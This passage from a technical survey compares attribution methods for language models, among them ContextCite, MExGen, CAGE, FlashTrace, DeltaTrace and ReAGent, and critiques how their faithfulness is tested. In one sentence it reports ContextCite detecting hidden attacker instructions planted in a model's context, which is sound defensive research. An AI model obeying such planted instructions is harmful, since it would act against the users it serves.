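Software toolkits have defaults for some of these choices. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) explains each generated token in turn, usually through its logit or probability, and produces a grid with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. Users can choose another target, such as the difference between the probabilities of two tokens.

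Sarti and colleagues used this option to study gender bias in a Turkish-to-English translation system. They put the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he", "she" or "it", in sentences about 49 occupations. The probability of the pronoun the system chose was unrelated to the occupation's gender imbalance, but the difference between the probabilities of "she" and "he" was correlated with the share of women in the occupation, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.44.

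Captum, the toolkit that Miglani and colleagues describe, uses fixed-response scoring by default for methods that alter the prompt. The target is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, and only parts of the prompt receive scores. If the user supplies no response, the model generates one by picking the most probable token at each step, up to a default limit of 25 tokens set in Captum's source code. Most of these methods can also report scores for each output token, but LIME and KernelSHAP cannot, according to the documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*. For the prompt about Dave, either method would give only scores for the whole response, so a user would not see that the city contributed more to "golf" than to "hiking".

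Nguyen writes that Inseq and Captum both typically explain one next token and include the generated prefix among the features they score. This description is more accurate for Inseq than for Captum's default.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use fixed-response scoring to find which sentences of a document led a model to its answer. The procedure closely resembles LIME:

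1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete each source with probability one half. Record the result as a list $v$, with 1 for each source that remains and 0 for each that is gone.
3. Compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given the shortened context and the unchanged question.
4. Convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$, which can take any value.
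5. After $n$ such copies, fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from $v$, using Lasso to set weak weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every altered copy of the context equal weight, so its linear model has to fit contexts with about half their sentences missing. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each, as a linear model assumes. Only 32 copies were enough because the number needed grows with the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

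Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two tests. The first, a deletion test like comprehensiveness, measures how far the response's log-probability falls when the $k$ highest-scored sources are removed. The second, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response.

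The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 copies of the context, each with some sentences deleted, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, removing one sentence at a time, and scoring each sentence by its similarity to the response. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. As with LIME on the ERASER benchmark, the tests favour a method that learns its scores from deletions.

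Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble when several sources contain the same information. Suppose any one of five sentences is enough for the answer, so that the score is 1 if at least one remains and 0 if all are gone. The best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 1/16, before Lasso shrinks the weights further. A random copy has a 1 in 32 chance of lacking all five. With 32 copies, there is a 36% chance that none lacks all five, in which case every sentence gets a weight of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the linear model on a few extra deletions, but here those would usually miss the problem too.

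Pramanik and colleagues also criticise ContextCite for being sensitive to redundancy, and describe it as limited to sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on single words, but it predicted the effects of deletions less well. They suggest this may be because a response depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Sentences also depend on each other. If one sentence introduces John, the next introduces Charlie and a third begins with "He", deleting the second changes who "He" refers to.

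A sentence can score high without supporting the response, because the score measures whether the model used the sentence, and the model may have misinterpreted it. A sentence that states the answer can also score near zero if the model could already answer from its training. ContextCite is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a citation is correct, but it is useful for debugging. In tests where an attacker had hidden instructions in the context, ContextCite scored the attack above every other source more than 95% of the time. Some of these test sets had only about 20 examples each.

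### When only the text is available

Some companies provide access to a model's text but not its probabilities, which rules out fixed-response scoring. MExGen, the framework Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, can work from the text alone. It deletes part of the context, lets the model generate a new response, and uses a function called a scalarizer to score how similar the new response is to the original.

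In their illustration, the model reads a short biography and answers the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" with "She was born and raised in Houston". Three shortened versions of the biography give these results:

| What remains of the sentence about Houston | New response | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Born and raised in Houston" | "She was born and raised in Houston" | 1.0 |
| "Born in Houston" | "She was born in Houston" | 0.4 |
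| Nothing | "Not in the context" | 0.01 |

An attribution algorithm can use these numbers like any other target score. MExGen scores sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, so it needs fewer model runs on long documents. One of its algorithms is a version of LIME that removes at most two or three parts at a time, so its altered inputs stay much closer to the full context than ContextCite's do.

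In the illustration, the second response answers the question just as well as the original, but its similarity is only 0.4 because it leaves out "raised". The scalarizers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues test define similarity in different ways. One compares numerical representations of the two whole texts, and another, BERTScore, matches their tokens. A third uses a separate model to judge whether the new response follows from the original.

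Generating a new response can also hide an effect. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Houston" from 0.99 to 0.60. A model that always picks the most probable token will still write "Houston", so the similarity stays at 1.0 and the sentence scores zero. Fixed-response scoring measures a drop of 0.50 in the log-probability.

These differences affect the rankings. Where probabilities were available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also explained the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. With a small summarization model, scores from this target had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores from five text-only scalarizers, which correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95. In deletion tests, each target generally did best when the test measured the same quantity. Log-probability also did well in tests that measured other quantities, so they recommend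 it when it is available.

Of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought that the explanation based on BERTScore better showed how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the one based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. The survey is weak support for this because it measured perceptions, as they acknowledge, and the participants had no way to see what the model had relied on.

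### Five parts of an attribution question

Nguyen proposes that researchers state these choices explicitly in what he calls an Attribution Contract. It has five parts: the score, what the analyst holds fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the features eligible to receive attribution. Three of the methods above fit into it as follows:

| Part | Contrastive attribution | ContextCite | MExGen with text only |
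|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Difference between two logits | Log-odds of the response | Similarity to the original response |
| Held fixed | The rest of the text so far | The question and the original response | The question |
| Output | One next token | A response, or a sentence of it | The content of a response |
| Process | One step of generation | All steps, with the original tokens | A new generation |
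| Eligible features | Every token so far | Sources in the context | Sentences, phrases or words in the context |

ContextCite and MExGen both score parts of a document, but they differ in the other four respects shown in the table. Their scores may therefore disagree without either being wrong. Nguyen applies the same reasoning to tests, arguing that a test that generates a new response is not a valid check on an explanation of the original response's probability.

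To see how much the score alone matters, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients on a language model called OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen explained each answer token three times, through its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and compared how the three explanations ranked the prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Share of the top five tokens in common |
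|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is the most surprising, since a token's probability rises whenever its log-probability does. The gradients of the two are related by

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p,$$

so at any single input they rank the features identically. Removing one token at a time would also give identical rankings. Integrated Gradients can disagree because it averages gradients along a path from the baseline. On the probability scale, it gives little weight to the parts of the path where the answer token is improbable. The figure of 0.47 therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the score.

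Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and Integrated Gradients fails completeness on models of this kind. The median error was 47% of the change in output, even with 200 points on the path. Comparing two runs of the same score with different numbers of points would show how much of the disagreement is numerical error.

### Whether naming the choices is enough

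Nguyen concedes that the contract lists the choices without saying which to make, but argues that the right contract depends on what the analyst wants to know. This is a good answer for most of the five parts. For example, a developer who wants to trace a false statement in a summary back to the source document already knows which output to explain and which features are eligible. Writing these down is enough to rule out methods that explain the whole summary or score the summary's own words.

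This answer works less well for choosing which score to explain, because few people who ask why a model wrote "golf" have a preference between logits and log-probabilities. Yet the choice changed the attribution ranking of the prompt tokens in Nguyen's experiment.

A word that raises every token's logit equally has no effect on what the model writes, but it gets credit if the target is a single logit. Log-probability and a contrast between two tokens both avoid this problem. With probability as the target, a feature's score can shrink when other features supply more evidence, a weakness Shrikumar and colleagues identified in classifiers. Log-probability is therefore the safest default for explaining why the model wrote a particular token, and a contrast is better when there is a clear alternative.

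Even a complete contract does not determine the scores, because it does not specify the baseline or the removal operator. Nguyen treats these as part of the attribution method and recommends evaluating each method together with its contract. Two analysts could agree on all five parts of the contract for the prompt about Dave and still get different scores for "Palm Coast". One might delete the name, which measures how the output changes when the city is missing, while the other might replace it with "Seattle", which measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than Seattle.

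## Generated tokens as both output and input

A language model uses the words it has already generated to predict the next one, so an attribution method can score those words as inputs. The scores are often high because nearby text carries a lot of information about what comes next.

Nguyen describes how this can mislead someone tracing an error. A model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. The user attributes the invented word to the model's full input at that point, which is the document plus the summary so far. The words just before the invented one get most of the score, and the document gets little. The user may then conclude that the document did not matter and that the model generated the fact from its own earlier words.

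The scores do not support that conclusion, because they show which tokens helped to predict the next token, and the user wanted to know which part of the document led to the invented fact. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The same problem arises when a model correctly translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow them, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black" in the prompt.

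The mistake can lead the user to the wrong fix. The user might change how the model selects tokens if its earlier output caused the error, but should look at the document if a passage there caused it.

### How much attribution the prefix receives

Nguyen measured the prefix's share with the set-up from his comparison of logits and log-probabilities, which used Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B. Ignoring signs, the attribution was divided as follows:

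| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions to the model) | 10% |
| Template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends | 36% |

The generated prefix received more attribution than the question, even though the answers were short and the first token of each had no prefix. Much of the attribution to template tokens went to the first token of the text, which has no content but tends to receive a lot of attention in language models.

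Nguyen held the prefix fixed to explain an answer token by the prompt alone. In Integrated Gradients, this means that the baseline also uses the prefix's real embeddings, so the prefix does not change along the path and its attribution is exactly zero. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56% of their top five tokens.

The order of the prompt tokens changed because the gradients now came from inputs with an intact prefix, whereas before the prefix had faded in along with the prompt. Hiding the prefix's scores would not have changed the order. Numerical error may again account for some of the change.

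Holding the prefix fixed can also hide the document's influence. In the earlier example, the model could read the man's year of birth again in its own response. Nguyen notes that these scores add up only to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, so a low score for the document doesn't show that it was irrelevant.

### Passing influence back to the prompt

Direct attribution, the usual method for longer responses, scores prompt tokens only by their immediate effect on each generated token. It discards the scores of generated tokens and adds up those of prompt tokens. The year of birth in the context therefore gets credit for the man's age only to the extent that it made "34" more likely when "1990" was already in the response.

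Walker and Ewetz keep the discarded scores and use them to trace influence further back. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), works as follows:

1. For each generated token, score every earlier token, whether it is from the prompt or the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each generated token's scores by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
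4. Pass the share of each earlier generated token back to the tokens it drew on, until everything has reached the prompt.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$ that comes from token $j$, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens. The total influence is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate token, the third is influence through two, and so on. The series ends because every step leads to an earlier token. To explain a token, one reads the prompt columns of its row in $Y$. To explain several tokens, one adds their rows.

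Suppose a prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model generates two more with these shares:

| Generated token | From A | From B | From the first generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the second token, direct attribution gives A 0.1 and B 0.3, so B ranks first. CAGE also divides the 0.6 from the first generated token:

$$A: 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58, \qquad B: 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42.$$

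Now A ranks first, because most of its influence on the second token passed through the first token. For both tokens together, direct attribution gives A 0.9 and B 0.5, so the two methods agree on the order. The choice of method therefore probably matters most when explaining the end of a long response, such as its final answer.

### CAGE's results

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences to save computation, and tried five base methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They used three datasets:

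- **Math** has arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The output to explain is the sentence with the final answer.
- **MorehopQA** has questions that require several facts and a further step, such as counting letters in the first name of a film's director.
- **Facts** gives the model nine claims and asks it to list three. The output to explain is two of the three.

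On Math, they measured coverage, the fraction of the real sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. With four real sentences, each should get between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458, with a base method called ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B. These are the three losses:

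| Base method and model | Direct | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.399 |

The losses are small, but coverage is a poor measure. If the real and unrelated sentences alternate, as in the paper's illustration, giving every sentence the same score achieves perfect coverage. Coverage therefore rewards spreading attribution evenly, and passing influence back through several sentences often spreads attribution.

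The deletion tests are better evidence. They replaced the highest-scored prompt sentences with end-of-text markers and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets, four models, five base methods and two measures. One measure was the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). The other, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match the falls in probability.

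The gains averaged 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset and models, but individual gains varied widely. For Qwen 3 8B, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 on MorehopQA with occlusion, but only from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts with a method that compares whole next-token distributions.

### Three assumptions behind the matrix

CAGE assumes that no token has negative influence. Suppose the second generated token has raw scores of −1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for the first generated token, which came entirely from A. The net influence of A is −1 + 2 = 1, the same as B's. CAGE sets the −1 to zero and gives A two thirds of the credit. It also cannot identify a sentence that made the right answer less likely, because every score is zero or positive.

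Walker and Ewetz reply that negative scores make the calculation unstable, because the scores change sign and grow in size along a chain. This problem affects only methods that pass scores from one step to the next. AttriCoT, from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), keeps both positive and negative scores. It removes one part of the prompt or reasoning at a time, measures the change in the average log-probability of each later part, and fits a linear model to these changes. With single removals and no penalty on the coefficients, each coefficient is the effect of removing that part, so this version is occlusion applied to every step. AttriCoT did better than an earlier masking method on deletion-style tests, but Wei and colleagues did not compare it with CAGE, and users must trace any chain from step to step themselves.

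The second assumption is that each token's shares add up to 1. In the worked example, the first generated token's shares were 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Its raw scores could have been 8 and 2, or 0.08 and 0.02 if the prompt hardly affected it. CAGE gives A 0.58 in both cases.

Walker and Ewetz tested these two assumptions by relaxing them on 100 MorehopQA questions. These are areas under the deletion curve, with lower being better:

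| Model and base method | Direct | CAGE | Without shares | Without shares, negatives kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, occlusion | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, occlusion | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

They write that relaxing either assumption consistently makes the results worse. Dividing the scores into shares did help a lot with occlusion, and on the 14B model it accounted for the whole gain over direct attribution. But the second row is slightly better without shares, and removing negative scores made almost no difference to this measure.

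*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, a method for models that process images as well as text. Instead of converting direct scores to shares, VTRACE divides them all by the largest one to get a matrix $W$, so a weak influence stays weak. It then multiplies each path by a factor $\gamma$, chosen by the analyst, for every step in the path. The total over all paths is $(I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$, which is CAGE's formula with $\gamma W$ in place of $A$.

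In one VTRACE example, the model's answer depended on a police officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked that part of the image 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second. VTRACE beat seven other methods on deletion and insertion tests, but it also adjusts the balance between image and text scores, so those results do not isolate the effect of adding up paths.

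The third assumption is that generated text passes on influence from its sources in the same proportions in which it received it. A generated sentence may take a name from one part of the prompt and a number from another, and the next sentence may use only the number. CAGE still gives the source of the name some credit for that next sentence. In the worked example, if the second token used only what the first had taken from B, the right scores would be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the reverse of CAGE's ranking.

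This makes one of the Facts examples hard to interpret. When explaining the second and third claims the model listed, CAGE also gave credit to the prompt sentence behind the first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model tracks which claims it has already used. But CAGE would have passed credit back to the first claim even if the later ones depended on it only for the list's format.

### FlashTrace

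CAGE requires scores for every generated token, so it is slow when a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a faster method that explains a whole stretch of tokens in one pass.

Inside a transformer, each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, partly by adding up contributions from earlier tokens. FlashTrace adds the lists of all the tokens it has to explain into a single list $\mathbf{Y}$. If $\mathbf{Z}$ is one source token's total contribution to $\mathbf{Y}$, its score at that layer is

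$$\max\big(0,\ \|\mathbf{Y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{Z}\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. The score is how much $\mathbf{Y}$ would shrink without that contribution. In an attention head, a source token contributes the same list to every later token, multiplied by a different attention weight. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first and do the expensive calculation once per source token.

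The first pass explains the answer and gives scores to both the prompt and the reasoning. The next pass, or hop, explains the reasoning, weighting each token by its score from the first pass. If $\rho$ is the share of the first pass that fell on the reasoning, the prompt's final scores after one hop are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)},$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are its scores from the two passes. With the shares of the worked example, this gives 0.58 and 0.42 again. Longer chains need more hops, although Pan and colleagues use only one in their main experiments.

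For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. IFR uses the same kind of score but explains one target token at a time and does not trace through the reasoning.

It is less clear that the extra hop makes the attribution more faithful. These are the areas under the deletion curve on MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B:

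| Method | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| IFR | 0.146 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 |
| IFR, traced through every reasoning token | 0.116 |

FlashTrace did about as well here without the hop, although Pan and colleagues write that one hop significantly improves faithfulness. On MAS, the hop improved the result only from 0.209 to 0.205. Tracing through every reasoning token did help IFR, but it took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. The comparison with plain IFR also gives tracing an advantage, because the test measured the probability of the reasoning and answer together, while plain IFR explained only the answer.

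There is also little evidence for the problem the hop is meant to solve. In a comparison on a single example, the share of attribution on generated tokens rose from about 80% to over 90% when Qwen 3 8B reasoned before answering, and the attribution identified fewer of the relevant prompt tokens.

### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid passing shares back by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. Their target score is the log-probability of a fixed response, $F(x; y)$. They run the model once on the original prompt $x_1$ and once on a reference $x_0$, in which end-of-text markers replace all the prompt tokens they want to explain. DeltaTrace then divides the measured difference among those tokens:

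$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y).$$

This is completeness with $x_0$ as the baseline. Scores can be negative, so a user can see which words made the response less likely. The user can also add up the scores within a sentence or passage.

DeltaTrace uses average slopes, as DeepLIFT does, but adds a rule for the products in attention layers, where DeepLIFT can violate completeness. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between the reference and the original prompt, while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2, so the product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, which attributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the weight and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to the value. These are also the Shapley values of the two changes.

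Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 13 tasks, using the examples that Pan and colleagues had released. Besides the area under the deletion curve, they measured recall, the percentage of the known evidence that the highest-scored parts of the prompt contain. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | FlashTrace, area | DeltaTrace, area | FlashTrace, recall | DeltaTrace, recall |
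|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys in a long text | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83% | 91% |
| HotpotQA (combine facts from several passages) | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75% | 85% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
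| MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the smaller area on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the smaller area on the other three, which asked for several keys. DeltaTrace had better recall on every task with known evidence, including those three. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a form of memory, DeltaTrace had the smaller area on nine tasks and again had better recall on all of them. The two methods took about the same time in a test on 16 examples.

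The deletion tests favor DeltaTrace because they measure the log-probability of the whole response while replacing prompt tokens with end-of-text markers. DeltaTrace divides up exactly that quantity using the same markers, whereas FlashTrace starts from the answer alone. The reference is also far off-distribution, because in some tasks it replaces an entire document with markers.

The recall results also cast doubt on FlashTrace's lead over older methods. On a task with three chains of variables, Pan and colleagues reported that the top 10% of tokens ranked by FlashTrace contained 70% of the evidence, compared with 14% for IFR. On the same task, Liang and colleagues found 72% for FlashTrace and 81% for IFR. Liang and colleagues ranked only the words of the passage, so words in the question could not take up places in the top 10%. This may explain much of the change, including which method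 scored higher.

### Explaining the answer or the whole response

DeltaTrace includes the reasoning in the output it explains, so it does not need to trace influence through the reasoning. A sentence that shaped the reasoning gets credit for the reasoning tokens directly. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses the same kind of target, scoring each prompt word by how much its removal changes the log-probability of the whole chain of reasoning. Direct attribution also captures the prompt's effect on the reasoning if it covers every token of the response.

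The drawback of DeltaTrace is that it counts every generated token, whether or not the answer depended on it. Suppose a misleading sentence in a problem leads the model to write a hundred tokens of a wrong approach, which it then abandons. The sentence can score high under DeltaTrace because it made those tokens more likely. CAGE and FlashTrace give the sentence much credit only if the final answer drew on those tokens, so their scores are closer to what a user wants when asking why the model gave that answer.

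DeltaTrace can also explain the answer alone, with the reasoning held fixed. A prompt word's score then includes its effect on how the model internally represents the reasoning tokens, but not its effect on which tokens the model wrote. CAGE and FlashTrace estimate this second effect with their rules for passing influence back. They also keep the original reasoning fixed, so none of these methods tests what the model would have written if the prompt had been different.

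## Faithfulness tests on autoregressive language models

Deletion and retention tests are easiest to apply to a language model when the output is a single next token. Even then, the evaluator has to define what counts as a change in the output. Zhao and Aletras's soft tests, which zero part of each token's embedding, were designed for classifiers and needed a new definition of output change before they worked on generated text.

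### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft tests in order to evaluate a new attribution method. ReAGent explains one next token at a time and needs only the model's probabilities:

1. Give every token in the text so far a random score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with suggestions from RoBERTa, a language model that fills gaps in text.
3. Run the model on the altered text and record $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the original next token.
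4. Raise the score of each replaced token by $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ and lower the other scores by the same amount.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the original next token is still among the model's three most probable, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, $\Delta p$ is 0.6 and each score moves by 1.39. A softmax makes the scores sum to 1, and the final attribution is the average of three runs.

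### From one probability to the whole distribution

For a classifier, the soft tests measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Zhao and Shan found that this measure does not work for next-token prediction. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of candidates, so almost any damage to the embeddings takes the original token's probability close to zero. Suppose that probability falls from 0.300 to 0.002 when the test removes important tokens, and to 0.004 when it removes unimportant ones. The falls are 0.298 and 0.296, which are too close to distinguish a good attribution from a bad one.

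They therefore compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Hellinger distance. If $p_k$ is the original probability of token $k$ and $p'_k$ its probability after the change, the distance is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p'_k}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the earlier example, where masking a word swapped the probabilities of two competing tokens, the distance is 0.32. With $H_0$ as the distance when every embedding is zero, the two tests become

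$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{del}}}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{ret}})}{H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{del}}$ and $H_{\text{ret}}$ are the distances after deletion and retention. Higher is better for both.

The new measures count any change in the distribution, no longer only a drop in the original token's probability. A deletion that makes the token more likely therefore also counts in an attribution's favour. ReAGent's own scores are based only on the original token's probability, so the test and the method have different target scores.

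Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **LongRA** prompts the model for one word that depends on an earlier one. A traveller lands in Japan, an irrelevant sentence follows, and the text breaks off after mentioning a stay in the capital.
- **TellMeWhy** asks why a character in a short story did something.
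- **WikiBio** gives the opening of an encyclopaedia article to continue.

They tested the single target word on LongRA and every fifth generated token on the other two. These are some of the averages over the six models, given as the logarithm of the ratio of each result to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random.

| Method | LongRA, Soft-NC | LongRA, Soft-NS | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC | TellMeWhy, Soft-NS | WikiBio, Soft-NC | WikiBio, Soft-NS |
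|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.402 | 1.136 | 4.504 | 1.024 | 1.982 | 1.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.865 | 0.451 | 1.536 | 0.045 | 1.384 | 0.765 |
| Gradient times input | 1.423 | 0.030 | 1.463 | −0.220 | 0.490 | −0.081 |
| LIME | 0.412 | −0.012 | 0.249 | −0.091 | 1.906 | 0.461 |
| Attention | −0.280 | 0.099 | 2.161 | −0.300 | 1.176 | 0.302 |

ReAGent's lead is less stable than it appears in the table. When Zhao and Shan varied its settings on the smaller GPT-2, its Soft-NC on LongRA ranged from 1.481 to 4.009, and the main results use the highest score. Two entries with identical settings scored 2.170 and 1.481. Integrated Gradients scored between them, at 1.827, on the same model and task.

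The ratios are also suspiciously large. If the logarithm is natural, 5.402 means that deletion guided by ReAGent moved the distribution about 220 times as far as deletion guided by random scores. Since the distance cannot exceed 1, deletion guided by random scores must typically have moved the distribution by less than 0.005, perhaps because it removed very little.

### Attributions that keep more words

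Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified the flaw that makes this possible. The soft tests use attribution scores as probabilities of keeping or removing each word, so the average score determines how much of the text survives. These two invented attributions rank four words in the same order, but the scores of A average 0.3 and those of B average 0.75:

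| Word | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the retention test, A keeps 1.2 of the four words on average and B keeps 3, so B's text will usually produce an output closer to the original. In the deletion test, A removes 1.2 words and B removes 3, so B will usually change the output more. B is therefore likely to score better on both tests even if it ranks the words no better than A.

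The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the $m$ new scores have the same average $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is about 0.54 for A and 2.56 for B. These values give the corrected columns, where the two attributions are nearly identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. An attribution that gives every word the same score below 1 no longer gets a perfect result, because each score becomes $\pi$.

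On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reordered the methods. The original and corrected results below are on different scales, so only their order is comparable:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
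| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing zeroes one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect. Random scores fell from second place to last, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second.

The results of the corrected deletion test are less reassuring. With Llama, random scores averaged 0.779 over five datasets, ahead of attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent. Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919, but mostly because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose results are several times larger than those of the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would be fourth. Huang and Chan also used results on these tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses, separately for each dataset and model.

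ReAGent did little better than random scores in the retention test (0.459 against 0.427) and slightly worse than them in the deletion test (0.761). Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps and two runs to save time, whereas it had previously taken between 108 and 364 steps on average before stopping, so their results do not refute the earlier ones.

The correction equalises the amount of text removed but does not make the altered text more natural. Huang and Chan's version randomly either keeps a word's embedding or sets all of it to zero, so the model still receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

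### Masking methods and masking tests

A method that computes its scores by damaging the input may have an advantage in tests that also damage the input. LIME and ContextCite raised this concern earlier, and it applies to several methods built for language models.

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, is partly a masking method. Its score for token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = M_i \big(0.5\, S_i + 0.5\, D_i\big).$$

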